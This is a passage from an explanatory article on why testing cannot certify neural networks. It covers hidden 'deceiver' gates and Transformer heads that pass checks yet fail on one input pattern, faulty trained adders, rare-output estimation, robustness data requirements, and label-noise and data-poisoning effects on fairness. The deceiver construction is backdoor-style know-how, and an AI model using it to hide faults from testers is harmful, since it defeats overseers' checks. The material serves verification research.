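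The theorem is about exact correctness, but the same construction works for monotonicity, which is a weaker requirement. Consider a rule with 100 yes/no features that accepts an applicant exactly when the first feature is "yes". The rule is monotone, since changing a "no" to a "yes" never turns an acceptance into a rejection. One extra gate can reverse the decision for any single one of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible applicants. All but two of these reversals break monotonicity, and a test can reveal the violation only if it includes that applicant.

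### The same result for Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind today's chatbots, process an input as a sequence of positions. Their attention heads combine information from different positions, weighting those with the highest scores most heavily. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis prove the same lower bound of 2ᵗ for Transformers with one extra attention head in the last layer and six extra numbers stored at each position.

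The extra head detects the pattern. It gives a score of 0 to positions outside the pattern, 1 to positions that match it and 2 to positions that conflict with it. It then averages a value, which is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, over only the highest-scoring positions. If any position conflicts with the pattern, only the conflicting positions are averaged and the result is 0. The result is 1 if everything matches. The network's last step uses this result to force the wrong answer.

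This Transformer is idealised, because real ones usually spread their attention over all positions instead of only the highest-scoring ones. But the extra capacity is tiny, and developers normally choose networks with far more capacity than the task needs.

### Allowing some errors

A tester might settle for a network that is almost always right. Whether that helps depends on how the tester counts the errors.

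Thirty yes/no inputs have about 1.07 billion possible combinations. If up to 1,000 wrong answers are acceptable, patterns of 19 bits still give a large lower bound. Each pattern covers 2,048 combinations, and its deceiver is wrong on at least 1,024 of them, which exceeds the limit. The certificate must therefore exclude every deceiver, which takes at least 2¹⁹ = 524,288 examples. In general, if the permitted number of errors grows only polynomially with the number of inputs n, the number of examples the certificate needs still grows exponentially.

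It is much easier to certify a network if a percentage of its answers may be wrong. If that percentage is 1 per cent, this argument yields a minimum of only 32 examples, however large n is, and certificates of manageable size exist for the classes that Back de Luca and Fountoulakis study. But 1 per cent of 1.07 billion inputs is more than ten million wrong answers. The 3/n rule involves the same trade-off, since a few hundred tests without an error can limit the error rate but still allow a huge number of errors.

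### Faulty networks that passed their checks

This problem can also arise in training, without anyone deliberately building a deceptive network. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis trained small Transformers, with about 205,000 weights each, to check proposed sums of two binary numbers. The examples were correct sums and sums with one wrong bit. During training, the networks also received the intermediate steps of the addition, such as the carries, which should have helped them learn the real procedure.

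Before training, the researchers set aside a quarter of all pairs of numbers for a final test. They accepted a network only when it made no errors on two fixed sets of examples, one from the training data and one from separate validation data. At 10 bits, each set had 240,000 examples. They collected 150 accepted networks at each bit length and then ran the final test on them.

| Length of the numbers | Examples in the final test | Faulty networks, out of 150 | Median errors per faulty network | Fewest examples that expose them all |
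|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 163,840 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 bits | 3,145,728 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 12 bits | 58,720,256 | 44 | 15.5 | 40 |

Most of the accepted networks made no errors in the final test. That does not prove them correct, because the test covered only a quarter of the pairs and only wrong sums that were off by one bit. The share of faulty networks rose steeply with length, but part of the rise may come from a more thorough search, because the final test grew 358-fold while the checks stayed about the same size or grew much less.

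The errors were about as rare as the checks could guarantee. For a 10-bit network that made no errors on 240,000 validation examples, the 3/n rule allows up to about 39 errors in the final test, and the worst network made 29. The rule does not strictly apply, because the examples came in related groups of twelve and training continued until a network passed, but it gives the right order of magnitude.

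The ten faulty networks at 10 bits all made their errors on different examples, so no example could expose more than one of them. Ten examples were enough to expose all ten networks, but choosing them required already knowing where the errors were. Uniform sampling required 3,010,601 examples, or 95.7 per cent of the final test, to expose all ten with 95 per cent probability. The number is so high mainly because at least one network made only one error, and a random sample has a 95 per cent chance of including a particular example only if it contains 95 per cent of all the examples. For a single network with five errors, the median, about 1.4 million examples would give the same probability.

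Sampling where errors were more likely helped somewhat. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also sampled only from correct sums and sums with one of the three highest bits wrong. At 10 bits, this subset made up a third of the final test and contained 65 of the 72 errors. At 12 bits, it contained 80 per cent of the errors, but one faulty network had none in the subset, so this method could not have caught it.

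### Ways around the lower bound

The lower bound is a worst-case result. It allows the network to be any function that the architecture can compute, but training may mostly produce networks from a much smaller class that is easier to certify. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis leave open whether it does. Their experiment shows that training can produce faulty networks whose errors hardly overlap, but only 55 of the 450 networks were faulty. The results also cover only three lengths, and do not show that certificates for trained networks must grow exponentially. Turning a short list of examples into a proof would first require proving that training always stays within the smaller class.

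Training's built-in biases do not always help. György and colleagues consider ordinary networks that are trained by gradient descent, from random initial weights, to decide whether one number is greater than or equal to another. These networks treat all input features alike and both labels alike. Swapping the two numbers and also swapping the labels "yes" and "no" turns the rule "greater or equal" into "greater", so training has no built-in bias toward either rule. With fewer than about 560 trillion uniformly random examples, it fails to learn the exact rule "greater or equal" at least a quarter of the time.

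Testers can also use earlier results to choose the next input, instead of sampling at random. In Kaur's example, a search finds a harmful output in 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. One search that finds nothing harmful is then as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts without a failure on a benchmark where unsafe models fail once in 1,000 prompts and acceptable ones half as often. The percentages are illustrative, and someone would have to measure them for a real search. If the search succeeded equally often against both kinds of model, finding nothing would not be evidence of safety.

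A steered search can even estimate how often a rare failure occurs. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied small Transformers that produced certain outputs between once in 100,000 and once in a billion random inputs. They measured the true rates with about 4.3 billion runs but allowed each estimation method only 65,536. Importance sampling, one of their methods, did better than plain random sampling. It draws more inputs of the kind that tend to produce the output, then gives each one less weight to correct for this. If the search never finds an input that produces the output, however, the estimate is likely to be zero even though the true rate is not. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to partly written responses, continuing more of those that seem likely to lead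 to the rare event.

Finally, the lower bound applies to people who see only inputs and outputs. Anyone who can read the weights has more information, and could notice an extra gate with an enormous weight. In the sphere experiment, the narrow model made no errors on 20 million test points, but checking 500 numbers computed from its weights showed that it was faulty. Verifiers also work from the weights, though an ordinary network is much harder to analyse than that model.

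Access to the weights can also improve statistical estimates. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) approximates a network's average output without running any inputs through it. The method starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates approximately how each layer changes it. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it was in some cases over 100 times more efficient than sampling, and its advantage grew as the event being estimated became rarer. But the networks had random weights instead of trained ones, the inputs followed a simple bell-curve distribution, and the result was an estimate with no guarantee for any individual input.

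## How much more data does a robust or fair network need than an accurate one?

Francobaldi lists scarce data as one of three reasons why training gives no guarantee. If he is right, some amounts of data should be enough for accuracy but too small for robustness, and adding data should make networks more robust. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that robustness needs more data than accuracy in a model simple enough to work through by hand.

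### Many weak hints

The model has two equally likely classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and each input has d features:

x = y·μ + noise

Here μ is a fixed but unknown list of d numbers, each about 1 in size. The noise in each feature follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, which grows in proportion to d^¼. With 10,000 features and σ = 5, it is hard to tell the class from any single feature, but using all of them together is reliable.

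A simple learner estimates μ by averaging y·x over the n training examples. It classifies a new input by the sign of the score w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, where w is the estimate. Suppose every entry of μ is +1 or −1 and the learner has only one training example. The score of a new positive input is then 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,600. Zero is almost four standard deviations below that average, so the classifier is wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

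An attacker who can change each feature by up to δ = 0.5, a tenth of the noise, can lower the score by 0.5·(|w₁| + … + |w_d|). Each entry of w is mostly noise and has an average size of about 4.1, so the score drops by about 20,000 and nearly every input is misclassified. The noise in w does little harm on random inputs because it is unrelated to the noise in the input, so the errors mostly cancel. But an attacker can choose the direction of each change so that they all lower the score.

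Averaging more examples makes w less noisy. The table shows how many examples this learner needs for an error of at most 1 per cent when σ is half of d^¼ and δ stays at 0.5.

| Features | Examples for ordinary accuracy | Examples for robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | about 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | about 60 |
| 100,000,000 | 1 | about 510 |

Schmidt and colleagues prove that a number of examples proportional to δ²√d is enough for robust accuracy when δ is a small constant, and that no learning algorithm can do much better. With fewer than about δ²√d / log d examples, any learned classifier is wrong on about half of the inputs under attack, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

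The lower bound holds for every algorithm because the same attack works against all of them. If the entries of μ are drawn from a bell curve, the entries of the best estimate of μ after n examples have a typical size of √(n/(σ² + n)), which is small when n is far below σ². The attacker subtracts this estimate from every positive input and adds it to every negative one. Given the training data, both classes then follow the same bell curve around zero, so no classifier can tell them apart. Because σ² grows like √d, n has to grow almost as fast as √d before the attacker needs changes larger than δ.

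How much extra data robustness requires depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every feature is either +1 or −1, and rounding each feature to the nearer of the two undoes any change smaller than 1. One example is then enough for robust accuracy as well as ordinary accuracy, although a linear classifier without the rounding still needs many more for robust accuracy. The handwritten digits in MNIST are nearly black and white, and a similar rounding step greatly reduced the number of images a network needed to become robust. It made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, which consists of small colour photographs.

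Schmidt and colleagues also found the gap in practice on CIFAR-10. They used adversarial training, which fits a network to the most harmful perturbed images that a search can find. The network fitted the training images even under attack. It classified about 87 per cent of unaltered test images correctly, but only 47 per cent of those under attack. Its robustness did not fully carry over to new images, as one would expect if the training set was too small.

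### Does robustness always cost more data?

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that every class of functions with finite VC dimension can be learned robustly whatever the distribution, but that the learner must sometimes output a function from outside the class. The VC dimension is the largest number of points to which the functions in a class can give every possible combination of labels. If it is finite, a learner with enough random examples can also get arbitrarily close to the ordinary accuracy of the best function in the class.

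The counterexample is a class whose functions all label a set of widely spaced points correctly, but have small flaws next to some of those points. No two functions share a flaw. A learner can discard the functions with flaws near its training examples, but the one it keeps may have flaws near other points. A majority vote among three of the functions avoids the problem, since at most one of them is wrong at any given place. The vote has no flaws, so it is not in the class.

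The 2019 method could need a number of examples exponential in the VC dimension. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, and Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, have since independently proved that if some function in the class is perfectly robust, the worst-case number of examples for robust learning is the same as for ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. Hanneke and Shaeiri also proved this for the case where no such function exists. Both methods train robustly on many random subsets of the data and combine the resulting functions by voting.

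These results are compatible with the two bell curves, because a worst-case number has to cover distributions on which even ordinary accuracy takes a lot of data. For linear classifiers, that worst-case number is proportional to d, which is far more than √d. Accuracy takes unusually little data on the bell curves, and robustness takes a lot only by comparison.

So robustness doesn't always require more data, but Montasser proves that, for some classes, the number of training runs must grow exponentially with the VC dimension, however many examples there are. Each run must also find the function with the fewest robust errors on its examples, which real adversarial training only approximates. The resulting guarantee is only statistical, because it limits the share of inputs with a harmful perturbation nearby, and that limit shrinks roughly as 1/n at best.

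### More data may need a larger network

A network that fits noisy data closely has to bend sharply unless it is very large. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove a lower limit on its Lipschitz constant L, the steepest slope of its output in any direction. Leaving out logarithms and a factor for how closely the network fits the noise, the limit is

L ≥ √(nd/p)

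where p is the number of weights. About n weights are usually enough to fit n examples, but a gentle slope takes about n·d. For MNIST's 60,000 images of 784 pixels, that is 47 million weights instead of 60,000.

The proof resembles the counting argument for generalisation bounds. In high dimensions, a function with a gentle slope has nearly the same value on almost all inputs, so it is very unlikely to match random labels. The probability that it matches n labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). The probability that at least one of N such functions does so is at most N times larger, and for a network with p weights, ln N is roughly proportional to p. A good fit is therefore improbable unless p is at least about nd/L².

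If the number of noisy examples doubles while the network stays the same size and still fits the noise, the lower limit on its slope rises by 41 per cent, so more data can make robustness harder to achieve. Stopping training before the network fits the noise avoids this limit. A large network can still be steep, because the law gives a necessary condition for a gentle slope, not a sufficient one.

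Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with real networks but call the comparison highly speculative. They correct for the fact that images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels, and estimate that a robust network for MNIST needs 1 to 10 million weights. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10 to 90 per cent at roughly 200,000 weights and reached 95 per cent at 3 million. For ImageNet, a much larger photo collection, Bubeck and Sellke estimate at least 10 to 100 billion weights, at a time when robustly trained networks had at most about a billion. The constants proven so far give much weaker bounds than these estimates. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) gives an explicit version of the law with a factor of 1/512. Even under favourable assumptions, this version no longer forces the slope on MNIST above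 1 once a network has a few hundred weights.

### Small groups

For group fairness, the total amount of data can matter less than the size of the smallest group. Suppose a model accepts half of the applicants in a random sample of n people from one group. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the group's true acceptance rate is approximately

0.5 ± 1.96 · √(0.5 · 0.5 / n)

Suppose the true rate is 50 per cent in both groups. The rate measured on 10,000 people from one group will usually be within 1 percentage point of that, and the rate measured on 100 people from the other will usually be within 10 points. The uncertainty in the difference between the two measured rates is also about 10 points, because nearly all of it comes from the smaller group. Even though the true rates are identical, the measured rates will differ by more than 5 points about a third of the time. A developer who adjusts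 the model until the measured rates match may therefore create a difference in the true rates where there was none.

Equalised odds makes the problem worse because it compares acceptance rates separately among qualified and unqualified people. If only 20 of the 100 are qualified, the interval for their acceptance rate is roughly plus or minus 22 points.

Collecting more data in the same proportions is an inefficient way to make the small group's estimate more precise. The interval's width is proportional to 1/√n, so the small group needs 10,000 people to match the precision of the large one, and the whole dataset would have to grow to about a million. Adding people only from the small group would take 9,900 more.

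Errors on a small group have little effect on average accuracy, so training for average accuracy may do little to correct them. If the group makes up 1 per cent of the data, a classifier that misclassifies every member can still be 99 per cent accurate.

Individual fairness doesn't depend on group sizes in this way. A model that receives no information about sex gives the same score to two applicants who differ only in sex, whether the training data contain 100 women or none. But applicants who differ slightly in other ways may still get very different scores.

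### What extra data did for robustness

Extra data has clearly helped on CIFAR-10. The usual test on the RobustBench leaderboard lets an attacker change each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, searches for a change that makes the network misclassify the image. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which AutoAttack finds no such change.

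Unlabelled photographs were one early source of extra data. In the bell-curve model, a single labelled example is enough to train a classifier that is almost always right on unaltered inputs, and that classifier can then label more examples for robust training. On RobustBench, a 2019 network trained with unlabelled photographs has a robust accuracy of 59.5 per cent. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), a network with the same architecture reaches 67.3 per cent after training with images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Other training details also differed, so the generated images may not explain the whole difference.

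Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested how far this could go. They trained networks of different sizes on up to 100 million generated images and fitted a formula to the results:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The second term is the effect of limited data, which shrinks toward zero as D grows. E remains however large N and D become. The formula also accounts for image quality, since poor images limited the benefit of adding more.

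A larger network based on these results and trained with 300 million different generated images reached 73.7 per cent robust accuracy, compared with an earlier record of 71.1. The formula implied that robust accuracy would level off near 90 per cent even with perfect images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

Some of the remaining errors come from invalid test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 reviewed the 2,629 attacked images that the network misclassified, and the team judged 727 of them invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or turned it into something else. Without those 727 images, the network classified 79.5 per cent correctly. The team estimated that people would classify about 90 per cent of all the attacked images correctly, which is close to the predicted ceiling.

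The best result in the RobustBench data analysed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) is 75.3 per cent, for the same attack and the same limit of 8 steps. The gain over Bartoldson and colleagues came from a method described in *MeanSparse* (2024), not from more data. The method modifies a network after adversarial training so that it ignores small variations in its internal features. The modified network classifies 93.6 per cent of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5 per cent for the best ordinary network.

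A shortage of data therefore explains part of the lack of robustness. But these experiments all used adversarial training, which already aims at robustness, so they do not show that more data would make a network trained only for accuracy robust. In the sphere experiment, ordinary training on 50 million examples still left errors close to typical points.

### A better score is still a score

AutoAttack can show that an image is not robust, but its failure to find a harmful change does not prove that none exists. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) ran a combination of seven attacks on small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and compared the nearest harmful change the attacks found with the true nearest one. The attacks overestimated the distance by 2 to 5 per cent on average. If the nearest harmful change to an image were 7.8 steps away, an overestimate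 of 3 per cent would put it just beyond a limit of 8, and the image would wrongly count as robust.

The 75.3 per cent is therefore an upper limit on the share of test images that are both correctly classified and truly robust. An exact check of all 10,000 test images could give the true share, but only for those images.

More data can increase the number of images with a proof of robustness if the network's design already makes such proofs possible. Some architectures cap the network's slope, so the gap between the two highest class scores gives a distance from the image within which the answer cannot change. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of such networks, reports an experiment by Prach and Lampert on CIFAR-10 in which doubling the training set raised the share of test images with both a correct answer and a proof by about 5 percentage points. The proofs come from the cap on the slope,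 so training on less data would reduce their number but not their validity.

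## What do errors in the data do to robustness and fairness?

Every label is correct in the bell-curve model of Schmidt and colleagues, but real datasets contain mistakes. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) found wrong labels even in MNIST and CIFAR-10, two of the most heavily studied image collections. Francobaldi lists such errors as one reason training guarantees nothing beyond accuracy.

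Wrong labels often do little harm to accuracy. A large network can fit every training example, including the mislabeled ones, and still predict well on new data, which statisticians call benign overfitting. However, according to *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026), almost all the theory of benign overfitting in neural networks requires data with far more dimensions than examples. Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022) found in *Benign Overfitting in Classification* that a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, overfitted benignly on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet.

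Even benign overfitting can make a network less robust. A classifier could give the right answer everywhere except at the mislabelled training points, where it repeats the wrong label. It would fit the training data perfectly, and its test error would be zero because a new input almost never exactly matches a training point. But an attacker who can move an input to the nearest mislabelled point could change the answer. The damage therefore depends on how many inputs are close enough to a mislabelled point for an attacker to move them there.

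### When a quarter of all inputs are close to a mistake

Sanyal and colleagues proved the first theorem about this, but they had to assume that the data form dense clusters, each containing only one class. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, removed that assumption. In their setting there are two classes, each training label is wrong with probability h, independently of the others, and an attacker can move an input by a distance of up to r. Take any region that contains a share M of all inputs, and let N be the number of balls of radius r/2 that it takes to cover the region. If the number of training examples m satisfies

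m ≥ (8N/(Mh)) · ln(2N/δ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all the training labels is vulnerable on at least M/4 of all inputs. An input is vulnerable if the classifier gives a wrong answer somewhere within distance r of it. The theorem applies to every architecture and every training method.

Suppose that 100 balls cover all the inputs, 5 per cent of the labels are wrong and δ is 1 per cent. The bound is then 16,000 · ln(20,000), or about 158,000 examples. The proof shows that mislabelled points turn up in all the balls that matter:

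1. At least one of the two classes contains half of all inputs or more. Consider only that class. On average it supplies at least 79,000 of the training examples, and the proof relies on only half of these, about 39,600, to allow for bad luck.
2. Ignore every ball that holds less than 0.5 per cent of the class. There are at most 100 such balls, so together they hold less than half of it. The remaining balls, which are the dense ones, hold at least half.
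3. A training example from this class lands in a given dense ball and has a wrong label with probability at least 0.005 · 0.05 = 0.00025. With 39,600 examples, a dense ball receives about ten mislabelled points on average, and the probability that it receives none is about 1 in 20,000. The probability that any of the dense balls receives none is therefore at most 0.5 per cent.
4. Two points in a ball of radius r/2 are never more than r apart. An attacker can therefore move any input of this class in a dense ball onto a mislabelled point, where the classifier repeats the wrong label. The dense balls hold at least half of a class that makes up at least half of all inputs, which is a quarter.

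A model that fits mistakes in its training data can also violate individual fairness. Suppose a clerk wrongly recorded one borrower as having defaulted, and a lender's model fits that record exactly. If the model accepts a nearly identical applicant, the pair is a counterexample to individual fairness because the model treats two similar people differently.

### Why the bound is out of reach for images

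The number of balls usually grows exponentially with the number of features. For MNIST, with changes of up to 0.2 in each pixel's brightness, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that the theorem needs at least 10⁷⁸⁴ examples. The balls here are cubes, and an exact count, with five along each of the 784 pixel dimensions, gives about 10⁵⁴⁸ of them, which would still require an impossible number of examples. Yet networks trained on only 50,000 MNIST images become less robust when some labels are wrong.

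Closing this gap with a better theorem would require further assumptions. Paleka and Sanyal consider inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions and an attacker who can move them by less than a quarter of its radius. They prove that some classifier can fit 1.01^d examples, including those with wrong labels, and still be robust on almost all inputs. This is possible because random points on a high-dimensional sphere lie far apart, so few inputs are close to a mislabelled example. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and for d = 3,072, 1.01^d is about 19 trillion.

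The theorem applies with much less data when inputs cluster. If a tenth of all inputs lie in a single ball of radius r/2, then M = 0.1 and N = 1. With 5 per cent label noise, about 8,500 examples are enough to make at least 2.5 per cent of all inputs vulnerable.

Robustness also depends on which labels are wrong. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks on a version of CIFAR-10 labelled by majority vote among three people, which left about 9 per cent of the labels wrong. A network that fitted all these labels was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels, while the same rate of uniformly random mistakes reduced robustness clearly more. Random mistakes also did more harm than human ones on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, where people got about 40 per cent of the labels wrong.

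A likely explanation is that people mostly mislabel unusual images, which have few others near them. The images that people got wrong had higher memorisation scores, which measure how much worse a network does on an image when it is left out of the training data. Random mistakes also fall on typical images, and Paleka and Sanyal prove that random mistakes are nearly as harmful as those an adversary places deliberately. Experiments with random label noise therefore probably overstate the harm that ordinary human error does to robustness.

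### Why real networks suffer sooner

Sanyal and colleagues made 4,000 training examples by adding random noise to one image of a 0 and one image of a 1, then flipped some of the labels. At one level of image noise, the networks still made almost no errors on new examples over a range of flip rates, but their error under attack rose sharply. Most successful attacks had moved an input close to a mislabelled training example, as measured by the network's internal features. The network fitted the correct labels first. Attacks succeeded much less often after 20 training iterations, when it had not yet fitted the wrong labels, than after 160, when it had.

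Paleka and Sanyal suggest that real networks lose robustness sooner than the theorem predicts because a network cannot confine a wrong answer to a single point. In their example, all the data lie on a horizontal line in a plane, and the classifier has a T-shaped region of wrong answers around each mislabelled point. The stem touches the line only at that point, but the bar runs above many correctly labelled inputs on both sides, so a small push upwards moves any of them into the region of wrong answers.

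With such shapes, a few labeling mistakes can make a large share of inputs vulnerable. A classifier that confined each error to the mislabeled point would fit the same data and remain robust on most inputs. The T only illustrates how training's implicit bias could make label noise more harmful. Paleka and Sanyal conjecture that, for networks with one hidden layer, the number of examples needed grows only polynomially with the number of neurons and features.

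Adversarial training can keep a network from fitting some of the noise in its training labels. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 9,000 of the 60,000 MNIST training images (15 per cent) and trained two networks on them all. The ordinary network fitted every label. The adversarially trained one failed to fit 997 labels, 994 of them random, so it still fitted most of the random labels. Adversarial training also leaves some rare but correctly labelled images unfitted, which lowers accuracy on similar test images.

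Removing every wrong label would not be enough to make a network robust, as Sanyal and colleagues themselves point out. The sphere experiment confirms this, because its labels had no noise and the network was still not robust.

### How more noisy data can make things worse

In regression, noise shifts each label by a random amount. Peng and Yang (2026) prove in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* that no method that fits such labels exactly can be as robust as the best method that doesn't, unless the attack is extremely small. The loss of robustness depends on n·r^d, where n is the number of examples, r is how far the attacker can move an input, and d is the number of features. This is roughly the number of training points the attacker can reach from a typical input. The attacker can move the input to whichever of those points has the largest label error,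 and the model reproduces that error.

If n·r^d is far below 1, the extra error is proportional to n·r^d. Once n·r^d reaches 1, the worst-case error under attack no longer shrinks towards zero, however much data there is. When n·r^d is much larger, the error grows in proportion to the logarithm of n·r^d, because the largest of many random errors tends to be larger than the largest of a few. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size.

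They found the same pattern in a simulation with one input feature. When the number of examples rose from 80 to 300, an ordinary smoothing method's squared error under attack fell from 0.19 to 0.12. For a method that fits every label exactly, the error under attack rose from 1.23 to 2.25, although this method is close to optimal without an attack.

Peng and Yang also trained a neural network to predict cars' fuel economy from weight and horsepower. Between epochs 30 and 1,000, its median error on unaltered test data rose by 14 per cent. The error more than doubled, from 1.31 to 3.04, under an attack that could change each feature by up to a tenth of its range. A developer who watched only the error on unaltered data would have seen little reason to stop training early.

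*The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows that fitting noise can make the error under attack grow very large even when the true function is robust. Not fitting the noise avoids this problem. Peng and Yang prove that a method can be as robust as any other, up to a constant factor, if it is allowed to miss each label by a margin proportional to √(ln n).

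### Tampered data and the smaller group

Group fairness can suffer from bad data even if the learner does not fit every label. Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, study the worst case, called malicious noise. Each training example has probability α of being exposed to an adversary, who can replace it with anything. The adversary knows the true distribution, the rest of the data and the learning algorithm.

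Let P be the smaller group's share of the population. Konstantinov and Lampert prove that for every learning algorithm there is a set of possible classifiers, a distribution and an adversary such that, with probability at least one half, the chosen classifier is worse than another one in the set on two counts at once:

extra error ≥ min{α/(1 − α), 2P(1 − P)}

extra gap in acceptance rates ≥ min{α/(2P(1 − P)(1 − α)), 1}

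For small α, the extra gap is therefore at least of order α/P. Neither bound depends on the number of examples, so more data cannot help. In a second theorem, the chosen classifier is as accurate as any in the set, but its gap is still larger than necessary by at least min{α/(2P), 1}, and nobody could detect this by measuring accuracy. The table gives both bounds when α is 1 per cent.

| Smaller group's share of the population | Extra gap, with some loss of accuracy | Extra gap, with no loss of accuracy |
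|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 points | 1 point |
| 10% | 5.6 points | 5 points |
| 1% | 51 points | 50 points |

For equal opportunity, which compares acceptance rates among qualified people only, the extra gap is at least of order α/P⁺. Here P⁺ is the share of the whole population that is both qualified and in the group with fewer qualified people. P⁺ can be very small even when that group is sizeable, if few of its members are qualified.

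The proof uses two possible worlds that differ only in two rare types of applicant. In the first, type C applicants are qualified members of the smaller group and type D applicants are unqualified members of the larger one. In the second, the reverse is true. The learner must choose between accepting C and accepting D. The adversary adds records from the other world until the corrupted data look the same in both, so any learner must choose wrongly at least half the time in one of them.

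This construction is artificial, because the learner has only two classifiers to choose from and even the right one is very unfair. If the smaller group makes up 10 per cent of the population, the right classifier has a gap of about 94 points and the wrong one has a gap of 100. Konstantinov and Lampert also give learning algorithms that, with enough data, keep the damage within a constant factor of these rates for any distribution and any adversary, so a small amount of tampering can do only limited harm when both groups are large.

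### What random decisions recover

Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, reach a more optimistic result by allowing some decisions to be random. Their classifier follows an ordinary rule with probability 1 − p and otherwise accepts the applicant with probability q, where p and q can differ between groups. They require the classifier to meet the fairness constraint exactly on the corrupted data and ask how much accuracy it loses on the true data compared with the best fair classifier.

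Under demographic parity, the loss is O(α), meaning at most a constant times α. No learner can do better against this adversary, even without a fairness constraint. The adversary can shift the measured acceptance rate of a group with share s by about α/s. Correcting that shift requires randomizing decisions for about α/s of the group, which is only a fraction α of the whole population.

Under equal opportunity, the loss of accuracy is Θ(√α), so a learner can always keep it to order √α but sometimes can't do better. In the hard case, the smaller group makes up a share √α of the data. Tampering with a fraction α of the data can then shift the measured acceptance rate of that group's qualified members by order α/√α = √α. The learner can match that shift in the larger group or make many errors in the smaller one, and either choice lowers accuracy by order √α. Ignoring constants, corrupting 1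 per cent of the data lowers accuracy by about 1 percentage point under demographic parity and 10 percentage points under equal opportunity.

According to Blum and colleagues, the earlier results imply that a learner restricted to the original rules suffers a loss that does not shrink with α. Allowing random decisions does not remove such a loss under equalised odds, or under predictive parity, which requires the same share of accepted people to be qualified in each group. If a group makes up 1 per cent of the data and the adversary controls another 1 per cent, the adversary can add a copy of every member with the opposite label, leaving no information in the data about who in that group is qualified.

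Blum and colleagues' result protects accuracy more than fairness, because the classifier is exactly fair only on the corrupted data. They show that tampering can shift a group's acceptance rate by at most α/((1 − α)s + α), where α is the fraction of the data that is corrupted and s is the group's share of the population. If the group makes up 1 per cent of the population and 1 per cent of the data is corrupted, this bound is about 50 percentage points. The classifier could therefore look perfectly fair on the corrupted data and still treat this group very differently in use.

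### Random mistakes average out, systematic ones do not

No attacker chooses the errors in ordinary label noise, and a learner that does not fit every label can average them out. Suppose that all applicants with certain features are qualified, but each label independently has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. A majority vote among 11 of their labels is wrong about 1.2 per cent of the time, and a vote among 101 is wrong less than once in a billion times.

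When labels are systematically biased, more data of the same kind only increases the learner's confidence in the wrong answer, because the bias does not average out. In the hiring example, only 45 per cent of the disadvantaged group's applicants who look qualified have a positive label. A majority vote among 11 of these labels wrongly gives "unqualified" 63 per cent of the time, and a vote among 1,001 does so 99.9 per cent of the time.

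Systematic bias can also leave robustness intact. If recruiters marked down every member of a group by the same amount, applicants in that group with similar features would still have similar labels. A network could then fit the records without sharp changes in its output, and a robustness test would not detect the bias.

### When a fairness constraint removes the bias

The hiring example shows why the equal opportunity constraint of Blum and Stangl can lead a learner back to the most accurate classifier. On the biased records, rejecting everyone in the disadvantaged group who looks qualified is right 55 per cent of the time and accepting them is right 45 per cent of the time, so rejection wins by 10 points. But equal opportunity would force the learner to reject similar applicants in the other group too. There, accepting them is right 90 per cent of the time and rejecting them only 10 per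 cent, a difference of 80 points. If r is the disadvantaged group's share of the population, accepting both groups has the lower total error whenever

(1 − r) · 0.8 > r · 0.1

which is true as long as r is below 8/9. If the recruiters overlooked nearly all the qualified applicants in the disadvantaged group, accepting that group would be wrong nearly every time according to the records. The constraint would then work only if r were below about 44 per cent.

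The full theorem also covers records that are missing from the data. Let η be the error rate of the best possible classifier, and ν the probability that a qualified member of the disadvantaged group has a wrong label. Let β₊ and β₋ be the probabilities that the data include a qualified or an unqualified member of that group. The condition is

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

together with a similar one that prevents the learner from accepting everyone. If the disadvantaged group makes up at most a quarter of the population, both conditions hold for every η below one third, however severe the bias is. Blum and Stangl assume unlimited data throughout, so the bias is the only obstacle.

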